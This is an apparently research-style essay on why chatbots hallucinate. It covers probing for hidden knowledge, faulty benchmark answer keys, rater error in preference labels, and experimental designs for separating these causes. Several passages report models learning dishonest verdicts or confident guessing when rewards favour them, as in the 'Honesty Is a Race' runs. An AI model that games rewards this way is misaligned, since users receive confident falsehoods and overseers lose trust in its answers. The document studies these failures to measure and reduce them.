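K is 1 when every right answer scores above every wrong one, and about 0.5 when the scores are random. K also depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than the best external score.

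One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Google's Gemma-2-9B scored six answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
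| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer orders three pairs correctly, its own verdicts order five, and the classifier orders all eight, which gives a K of 1. In 1,000 attempts, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses", one of the right answers. Even the classifier scored that answer below one half, so a K of 1 shows that the right answers scored higher than the wrong ones, but not that the model was sure of them.

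The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the dataset's answer if the model hadn't produced it. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders more than 99% of the time.

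The classifier had a higher average K than every external score, for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, in relative terms (0.7 compared with 0.5, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was good at judging proposed answers when asked.

On average, all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the model also had to give the dataset's answer a probability below 1%. Random ranking would seldom put the right answer first on the spouse questions, because the paper's counts imply that the models gave more than 200 different answers to each on average.

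These facts are of little practical use if the model never writes them. Choosing the highest-scoring sample raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing right answers had been added to the candidates.

The study didn't test the base models, so it can't show whether training on raters' feedback hid any of this knowledge. It also used fairly small models from 2024. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much apparently hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that a model can express when given the right prompt.

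### What the classifier has learned

The main objection is that a classifier might learn the facts from its own training labels, or detect something that merely correlates with correct answers. To guard against the first problem, Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 questions that didn't overlap with the test questions. They also used a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of hidden-state values and so can't do much reasoning of its own.

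The difficulty of the question is one possible correlate. A classifier could predict correctness fairly well just by recognising easy questions. Difficulty can't affect K, because K compares answers to the same question. Difficulty also matters in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which reports that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

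A classifier may also be detecting how likely the model is to write an answer, rather than whether the answer is right. *Inside-Out* trained its classifier on pairs made up of the model's most likely answer, when it was right, and a wrong answer from random sampling. The classifier often ranked right answers first even when the model had never sampled them. If it had learned only to spot likely answers, it would have ranked those near the bottom.

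The wording of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Every right answer in the training set matched the dataset's wording, and so did the right answers the researchers added later. The classifier may have learned to favour names written in that form, which would inflate the 9% figure.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) found in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that hidden states add little to the signals visible from outside the model. They first predicted errors from the question, the answer, the output probabilities and the agreement between samples, then added Llama's hidden states. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one. The hidden states raised AUROC by 0.004 when the model had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The outside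 signals were already nearly perfect on the first task, which left little room for improvement. These tests also compared answers to different questions, so they don't contradict *Inside-Out*.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of at most about three percentage points over predictions from the prompt alone, which was within the noise. One reason to expect this, according to the paper, is that whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, so the model needn't represent correctness.

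*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when a false answer comes from a strong association, the model produces it through much the same internal process as a true one. Naming Sydney as Australia's capital might be an example. Classifiers that read the model's internal states would then be least reliable on common misconceptions, which are the errors raters are most likely to share.

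If a classifier ranks the right answer first under these controls, the model probably holds some information about the fact. If the classifier doesn't, the model may lack the fact, or may hold the information in a form or layer the classifier couldn't read.

### Wrong answer keys

All of these tests rely on an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. For SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI kept only questions on which two people had independently given the same answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of them and disagreed with the key on 5.6%. About half of those disagreements came from faults in the dataset, such as ambiguous questions or conflicting sources, so OpenAI estimated the dataset's error rate at about 3%.

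Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) produced *SimpleQA Verified*, the revised version of SimpleQA that Epoch AI runs. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions. They checked these for conflicting sources, corrected some answers, and removed 145 (12%). This is well above 3%, perhaps because they had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which are more likely to have faulty answer keys. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, rose from 54.0 to 56.5. It reached 58.4 once the key accepted a range of values for numerical answers, such as the longitude of Lilongwe.

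Other audits have found from a few to a great many faulty items. *ListQA* (2026) reports errors in eight (1.7%) of 481 answers checked against Wikipedia tables, mostly because of ambiguous questions. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes an answer key that left out some correct answers, so models lost marks for giving them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four language models to flag suspicious labels in fact-checking datasets. The researchers then reviewed the flagged labels by hand, corrected the wrong ones and moved the ambiguous cases into a separate set.

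Very hard tests seem to have the most faults. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. They approved 668 as written, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Models' average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised test, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had been wrong.

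Even a modest share of faulty answers can dominate a low error rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 50 of them (5%), and the grader marks 80 answers wrong (8%). If the model is as accurate on those 50 questions as on the rest, and its own mistakes never match the key's, its true error rate e satisfies

0.95e + 0.05 = 0.08

so e is about 3.2%. All 50 answers to the faulty questions count as wrong, which leaves only 30 of the 80 as errors on sound questions. The measured rate is two and a half times the true one. If better training then halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall only from 8% to 6.5%.

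The measured rate can also be too low. If the model had learned the same 50 falsehoods that the key contains, the grader would mark those answers right. All 80 marked errors would be real, and the 50 unmarked ones would bring the true rate to 13%. A measured rate of 8% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 13%.

Many audits can find correct answers marked wrong or false answers marked right, but not both. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, taken from several tests. In three tests drawn from public exercises, 148 of 152 apparent errors came from faults in the test or its grader. One grader rejected P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent form √6P/18. These are reasoning problems, so the proportion may not apply to factual recall. The physicists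 reviewed only failures, so they could not find false answers that matched a false key.

A faulty answer key can also make a true answer look like a misconception. The model would give the same "wrong" answer however the question was worded, state it confidently and choose it from a list. A researcher might then blame the training text or the raters for an error that the model never made.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found wrong answer keys by comparing the answers of 114 models. Stronger models normally agree with the key more often than weaker ones, so the method flags questions on which they agree less often. A language model that weighed several other models' judgments classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The method could also flag a correct key if the strongest models made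 the same mistake, so someone still has to check the sources.

One reward model agreed with the tests' wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. In either case, its high score partly reflected the tests' mistakes.

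## Measurements that separate rater error from capability limits

The fourth premise, that rater error accounts for much of the hallucination in current chatbots, depends on how much hallucination would fall if raters stopped making factual mistakes. Auditing existing labels gives only indirect evidence of this. Sorting a chatbot's false answers by likely cause gives more direct evidence, and training copies of one model on different labels gives the most direct evidence of the three.

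### Auditing a sample of labels

A developer could draw a random sample of preference pairs from its training data and have experts recheck them using sources, but without seeing the original labels. The experts would mark each answer as true, false or impossible to settle. They would need the third option. When researchers re-examined summaries for *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, they dropped 181 examples because annotators couldn't decide whether a suspected error was real.

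Suppose the experts check 1,000 pairs and find 300 in which one answer is true and the other false. If the original label favours the false answer in 90 of these, 30% of the labels point the wrong way. That isn't a miss rate, because some raters may have noticed the error and preferred the answer anyway. If raters who miss an error choose at random, and those who notice it still choose the false answer with probability t, the share of labels favouring the false answer is

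m/2 + (1 − m)t

where m is the miss rate. An m of 60% with a t of 0 gives 30%, but so does an m of 0 with a t of 30%.

To tell these apart, the developer needs fresh raters who work under the usual conditions and report which answer they prefer and whether they think each one is true. They should report both while judging, because people are bad at reconstructing their reasons later. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people chose between chatbot answers. On some trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked why they chose it. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. One described a swapped answer as "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet.

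The audit should report miss rates separately by topic, difficulty and confidence of wording, which takes a large sample. Estimating a miss rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 false answers. Three topics, two levels of difficulty and two styles of wording make 12 groups, which need about 1,100 false answers in total. If a fifth of answers are false, the experts must check about 5,500 answers.

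*Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, reports that its professional annotators, who could use any fact-checking tool, each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one answer every four minutes. At that pace, auditing with two experts per answer would take about 92 working days in total, so a team of ten could finish in two weeks. Technical answers can take much longer. At 50 minutes per answer, the same audit would take about 1,150 working days.

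*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that comes close to such an audit. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors then reviewed it. The reviewers came from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code. They took a median of roughly 50 minutes per program, but still caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this first to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

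Planted bugs make it easy to calculate a miss rate, but that rate may not apply to natural errors. The contractors tried to choose bugs that a language model would sometimes overlook, so these were probably harder to find than average.

McAleese and colleagues also ran their trained critic, CriticGPT, on ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", and it found hundreds of errors, mostly in tasks other than code. Calculating the raters' miss rate would also require knowing how many errors they had caught and how many the critic had missed.

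Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, checked preference pairs on a much larger scale. Their annotators had to use a search engine for fact-checking tasks. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human labels as examples, and the project selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. The project aimed to build better reward models, not to measure how often the original raters had missed factual errors. The researchers credit the improvement in their reward models to the quality of the labels as well as their number.

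Language models can reduce the expert work in an audit by selecting which labels to recheck. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) flags labels that contradict language models' high-confidence predictions, and reports that removing or reversing flagged training labels improved performance by up to 4%. But experts won't recheck a wrong label if it matches the models' predictions.

Replacing the experts with language models is riskier. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic hallucination labels with human ones on 900 examples. The automatic methods agreed with a human annotator much less than two human annotators agreed with each other. One reason was that some prompts asked whether an answer was faithful to a source text rather than whether it was true. Asking about factual correctness reduced this bias in most models.

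### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

Experts are expensive, so researchers sometimes try to infer accuracy from agreement among ordinary raters. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method starts with a provisional verdict on each item, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates against those verdicts, gives the more reliable raters more weight, revises the verdicts, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that raters err independently given the truth about an item, so that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

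A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose each rater is equally accurate on true and false answers. Two raters with accuracies a₁ and a₂ then agree with probability

½ + ½(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

If Clara is right 90% of the time, David 80% and Elif 70%, Clara and David will agree on 74% of answers, Clara and Elif on 66%, and David and Elif on 62%. An analyst who knows only these three agreement rates, and assumes that all three raters do better than chance, can calculate each rater's accuracy exactly.

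Suppose all three raters share a misconception that leads them to the same wrong verdict on a fifth of the answers. They still err independently on the rest. Their agreement rates rise to 79%, 73% and 70%, and the same equations give badly wrong results.

| Rater | Accuracy with independent mistakes | Estimate | Accuracy with shared mistakes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 90% | 90% | 72% | 91% |
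| David | 80% | 80% | 64% | 85% |
| Elif | 70% | 70% | 56% | 78% |

The shared misconception made everyone less accurate and raised every estimate, because the method treats the extra agreement as a sign of skill.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves more generally that if raters' mistakes can depend on one another in any way, their verdicts alone give no information about what share of the answers is false. The proof uses the case of raters whose verdicts have no connection with the truth, where the same pattern of verdicts could appear whether 5% or 95% of the answers were false. The paper is about panels of language models, but the argument applies equally to people.

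Gold labels on a sample can put limits back. Suppose raters flag a share f of all answers as false, and an audit shows that they catch at least a share a of the false answers and approve at least a share b of the true ones. Chen and colleagues show that the share of false answers must lie between

(f + b − 1)/b and f/a

Suppose an audit shows that raters catch at least 20% of false answers and approve at least 95% of true ones. If they flag 10% of all answers, between about 5% and 50% of all answers are false. Raising the minimum catch rate to 50% lowers the upper limit to 20%. If the audit had instead found rates of exactly 20% and 95%, the share of false answers would be (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.20 + 0.95 − 1), or about 33%.

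Some newer methods try to model the influences that raters share. *CARE* (2026) accounts for influences such as a preference for long or well-formatted answers. *JABER* (2026) keeps both a correct label and a shared bias as possible explanations for agreement while more judgements are collected. These methods were developed largely for language-model judges, which often err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine such judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. An analyst still has to assume the right form for the shared bias or check that assumption against some gold labels.

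Methods of this kind are also hard to apply because they need several labels per item and a record of who gave each one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the preference datasets available to outsiders don't reliably identify the raters, and many have only one label per pair.

### Sorting 1,000 false answers

The fourth premise is about the false answers that a finished chatbot gives, while an audit describes the labels. A researcher could collect 1,000 of these false answers and sort them in two ways.

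The first measurement checks whether the model knows the true answer, using tests such as rewording the question or reading the model's hidden states. Wei and colleagues counted a question as beyond a model's knowledge if 256 sampled answers were all wrong. The second measurement checks whether fresh raters, given the usual pay, instructions and time, miss the model's false answers. The raters should see these mixed with true answers, or they would soon become unusually suspicious. The numbers below are illustrative.

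| | Raters miss the error | Raters catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the truth | 130 | 70 |
| Model doesn't know the truth | 470 | 330 |

The 130 errors that raters miss on questions the model can answer correctly are the best candidates for rater error. Better labels might have trained the model to give the true answers instead. Raters also miss 470 errors on questions the model can't answer correctly. Correct labels couldn't have supplied the truth for these, but they might have taught the model to abstain. The invented dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would probably belong in this second group.

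Raters catch the other 400 errors, so their ignorance is a less likely cause. In 70 of these cases the model has learned the correct fact, but it may have failed to recall it, or raters may have recognised such errors and tolerated them. In the remaining 330, the model has not learned the fact and something encourages it to guess, such as tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

The table shows only which errors raters miss, so it does not establish that raters caused between 13% of the errors (the 130) and 60% (the 130 and the 470). A model trained without raters would also make errors that raters would miss. Obscurity alone could produce many of the 470, because a fact about a minor poet is hard for the model to learn and hard for a rater to check. Raters could also have caused more than 60% of the errors. If raters often approve invented dates, the model may learn a general habit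 of guessing, and some of its guesses will be errors that raters can catch.

Comparing the share of false answers that raters miss before and after RLHF would help a little, but it can't show why the share changed. Suppose raters miss 40% of the earlier model's false answers and 70% of the chatbot's. Training may have removed mainly the errors they catch, or it may have made false answers more convincing, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. The chatbot may also be more knowledgeable and make subtler mistakes.

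### Training three copies of one model

A developer has to change the labels to measure their effect. The developer could train three copies of one base model with the same prompts, answers and training method, differing only in their labels. The first copy learns from production labels, which the company's raters normally produce, the second from gold labels, and the third from gold labels that also give credit for abstention.

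The gold labels should correct factual mistakes without changing the raters' other preferences. For example, the original raters could choose again after seeing an expert fact-check of both answers. They would then miss almost no errors, but could still prefer a wrong guess to "I don't know" if they found it more useful. The third set of labels would also remove that preference by ranking "I don't know" above any wrong answer.

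Suppose the first copy gives false answers to 20% of the test questions, the second to 14% and the third to 6%. Correcting the raters' mistakes removes 6 percentage points, and crediting abstention removes another 8. Capability limits probably explain many of the remaining 6. On this accounting, rater error causes 30% of the first copy's hallucination.

That figure depends on the order of the changes. A fourth copy, trained on production labels with credit for abstention, shows by how much.

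| False answers from the fourth copy | Points due to rater error, if corrected first | Points due to rater error, if corrected second |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 9 |
| 12% | 6 | 6 |
| 9% | 6 | 3 |

In the first row, crediting abstention removes only 5 points, perhaps because "I don't know" can't outscore wrong answers that raters believe. Correcting the raters' mistakes then removes the other 9. In the last row, the credit makes the model abstain on most of the questions where bad labels would have misled it, so better labels remove only 3 points. A fair report would give both figures, or their average, and say which change came first.

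The order of rewards may also affect training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, models had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules, and one verdict earned a reward even without proof. When researchers gave a low reward for the honest verdict from the start, the model's honesty on the affected problems fell to between 4% and 15% and never recovered beyond 47%. When they started with a generous reward and then cut it to the same low level, honesty stayed at 67% or higher in all three runs. Developers who correct labels after a model has learned to guess may therefore get a different result from those who start with good labels.

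The comparison also needs a large test. If each copy answers a different set of 1,000 questions, a fall from 20% to 14% has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 9.3 points. Giving all the copies the same questions reduces this error, and so does using more questions.

Results also vary between training runs. Chaduvula and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 0.8% for one model in their main results and 1.2% in a test of different amounts of data, although both figures apparently come from training on the same full dataset. Each copy should therefore be trained several times. The results should also include the shares of correct answers and of abstentions, because a model that always answers "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of zero.

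### The closest published comparison

Wei and colleagues came fairly close to this design. They trained the same models with the right-or-wrong reward, the reward that gives credit for abstaining, and RLHF. Without documents to consult, Llama gave wrong answers to 57.8% of the test questions after RLHF, compared with 63.3% under the right-or-wrong reward. The figures for Qwen were 62.5% and 70.6%. Both models gave far fewer wrong answers when abstaining earned credit.

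Wei and colleagues' comparison of human preferences with correct labels can't isolate rater error, because it changed the labels and the scoring rule at once. Hallucination rose when correct labels replaced human preferences, but the right-or-wrong reward also eliminated abstention, which had been 21.5% for Llama and 15.7% for Qwen after RLHF. The paper also doesn't describe where the preference labels for the RLHF runs came from, so the number of factual mistakes in them is unknown.

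Their other experiments show how sensitive the third copy would be to details. When Llama could consult documents, they varied the reward for abstaining on one set of questions, but always gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

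Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and about one point of right ones. Raising it again removed another 3.6 points of wrong answers and six points of right ones. The share of hallucination that researchers attribute to the scoring rule therefore depends on how much their chosen rule rewards abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and rewards an expression of uncertainty as much as a right answer. A Qwen model trained this way abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, while its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

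The training method mattered even more. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with DPO, on pairs in which a right answer was preferred to a wrong one or, for questions the model couldn't answer, "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer. The average rate of wrong answers with documents fell only from 54.1% to 51.1%. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the rate to 31.7% after three rounds, but it rose to 42.8% after a fourth. Reinforcement learning that rewarded abstaining lowered it to 18.8%. If a company compared production labels under one method with gold labels under another, the difference between methods could be much larger than the effect of the labels.

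F-DPO covers only one step of the design, and so does Wen and colleagues' run with correct rewards. A published comparison of all three sets of labels, using real production labels and expert corrections, is hard to find. AI companies have the data to run one and may have done so privately.

### Adding errors at known rates

Researchers outside AI companies rarely have production labels, but they can deliberately add errors to gold labels. In a dose-response test, they would train copies of a model with errors in, say, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the labels. One series would have random errors. In the other, errors would occur only in pairs where the false answer sounds more confident, and the wrong label would always favour that answer.

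Equal error rates should then have different effects. Suppose the false answer is the more confident one in 30% of the pairs.

| Labels wrong overall | Confident false answers that win, random errors | Confident false answers that win, confidence-linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 33% |
| 15% | 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% |

With random errors, the labels still favor the true answer in 80% of these pairs at the highest error rate. With confidence-linked errors, they favor it in only half of these pairs at a 15% error rate, and above that they train the model to prefer the confident false answer. If raters' shared biases cause much hallucination, false answers should increase sharply somewhere around 15% with confidence-linked errors and change much less with random ones.

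Researchers could also use real annotator mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a dataset with several kinds of corrupted labels. One kind replaces the final verdict with a single annotator's label wherever the two conflict, to imitate a badly trained rater. Another replaces final verdicts with dissenting labels at random, to imitate poor quality control. A third flips labels at random for comparison. The dataset is for training hallucination detectors, but the same methods would work on preference pairs.

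Before this training, the researchers should sort the test questions by whether the base model knows the answer, and keep the same lists for every copy. Bad labels can turn right answers into wrong ones when the model knows the fact. It has few right answers to lose on unknown facts, so the damage there should appear as wrong answers in place of abstentions. A single average could hide the difference, because a model might become more willing to answer everything, gaining right answers on some questions and wrong ones on others.

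The chatbot's reward can't be used to measure success. Wu had reward models trained on corrupted labels pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were swapped, a reward model trained on the uncorrupted labels rated the chosen answers no better than random ones. Yet the model trained on the swapped labels gave its choices higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. Choosing among finished answers takes much less compute than RLHF and could serve as a first test, provided that people or programs with reliable sources check the chosen answers.

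*Honesty Is a Race* compared a reward that depended on whether a checker accepted the model's proof with a lottery that initially rewarded the model just as often, regardless of its proof. At one setting, the model ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the affected problems in all four checker runs, while honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs. Average reward alone therefore doesn't determine what a model learns. A dose-response test could use a similar control, comparing labels tied to the truth with labels that favour guesses equally often but at random.

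Researchers can combine the audit with the dose-response curve to estimate how much confidence-linked mistakes contribute to hallucination, even if the company never trains a copy of the model on gold labels. If the audit finds these mistakes in 12% of production labels, the estimate is the hallucination rate at 12% on the curve minus the rate at zero.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions, although several could be right about the same chatbot.

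| Explanation | Effect of gold labels | Effect of crediting abstention | Typical false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters miss factual errors | Fewer falsehoods, especially where miss rates were high | Limited, while raters still believe the errors | Fresh raters miss them too |
| Raters knowingly prefer a confident guess | Little change if their other preferences stay the same | Fewer falsehoods | Fresh raters recognise them when asked |
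| Automatic scoring rewards guessing | Little change | Many fewer falsehoods and more abstentions | Mostly unknown facts, with answers that vary between attempts |
| The model lacks the knowledge or skill | Few extra right answers | Wrong answers become abstentions, not right answers | Tests find no sign of the true answer |
| The pretraining text contains the falsehood | Fewer falsehoods if the labels cover that misconception | Little change, because the model is confident | The base model gives the same false answer |

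In the dose-response test, only the first two explanations give a strong reason to expect more false answers as confidence-linked errors increase from zero to the rate found in production. If the rate of false answers stayed flat over that range, the result would count against both. If hallucination persisted without these errors and fell only when the model received credit for abstaining, the scoring rule would be the better explanation.

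Researchers should record such predictions before training. *Honesty Is a Race* did this for one condition, estimating that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker recovered, and all three lottery runs collapsed. Predictions about rater error are harder to make precise because the miss rates and the model's knowledge are both uncertain.

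### What could distort the results

Gold labels contain mistakes too. Suppose production raters miss 60% of errors and experts miss 15%. Switching to gold labels then removes only three-quarters of the missed errors. If hallucination falls in proportion, a measured drop of 6 points implies that removing all the missed errors would produce a drop of 8. Mistakes that experts and ordinary raters share don't show up in the audit. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes the same limitation in tests of language-model judges: any test that relies on human labels will count a model's errors as correct if people made the same ones.

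Wrongly rejecting true answers can lower a model's hallucination rate. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with simple rules, the chatbot's rate of wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but it also gave almost no right answers. The rules probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so the chatbot was rarely rewarded for guessing. Comparing hallucination rates alone would make the rules look like a better grader than the language model, even though they were worse.

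A larger reward model may also make up for poor labels. Among the Qwen reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on their selected data, the one with 0.6 billion parameters scored 68.3% on a test of preference for correct answers, and the one with 8 billion scored 75.1%. Wu's larger reward model also tolerated more swapped labels. All the copies in a comparison should therefore use reward models of the same size, and ideally the comparison would be repeated with a larger one.

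The mix of questions affects how much the result matters in practice. Suppose gold labels reduce false answers from 20% to 14% on obscure facts but make no difference to other questions, where the rate is 2%. If obscure facts make up a tenth of what users ask, the overall rate falls from 3.8% to 3.2%. Rater error would then account for about 16% of the false answers users see, compared with 30% on the obscure facts alone. The mix of training prompts also matters, because labels on essays and code may do little to teach a model when to admit ignorance.

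Researchers would probably run these experiments on small models, and the shares they measure may not hold for large ones. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen models with credit for abstaining and let them consult documents, wrong answers on one test fell by about two-thirds for the 3-billion-parameter model (from 45.4% to 16.2%) but by only a third for the 32-billion-parameter model (from 27.1% to 18.2%). Rater error could matter more as models learn more, because missing knowledge causes fewer false answers and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. It could also matter less, if large models rely more on what they know than on the labels. Repeating the comparison at three or four sizes would show whether rater error's share grows or shrinks with model size, though extending the trend to a company's largest model would still involve some guesswork.
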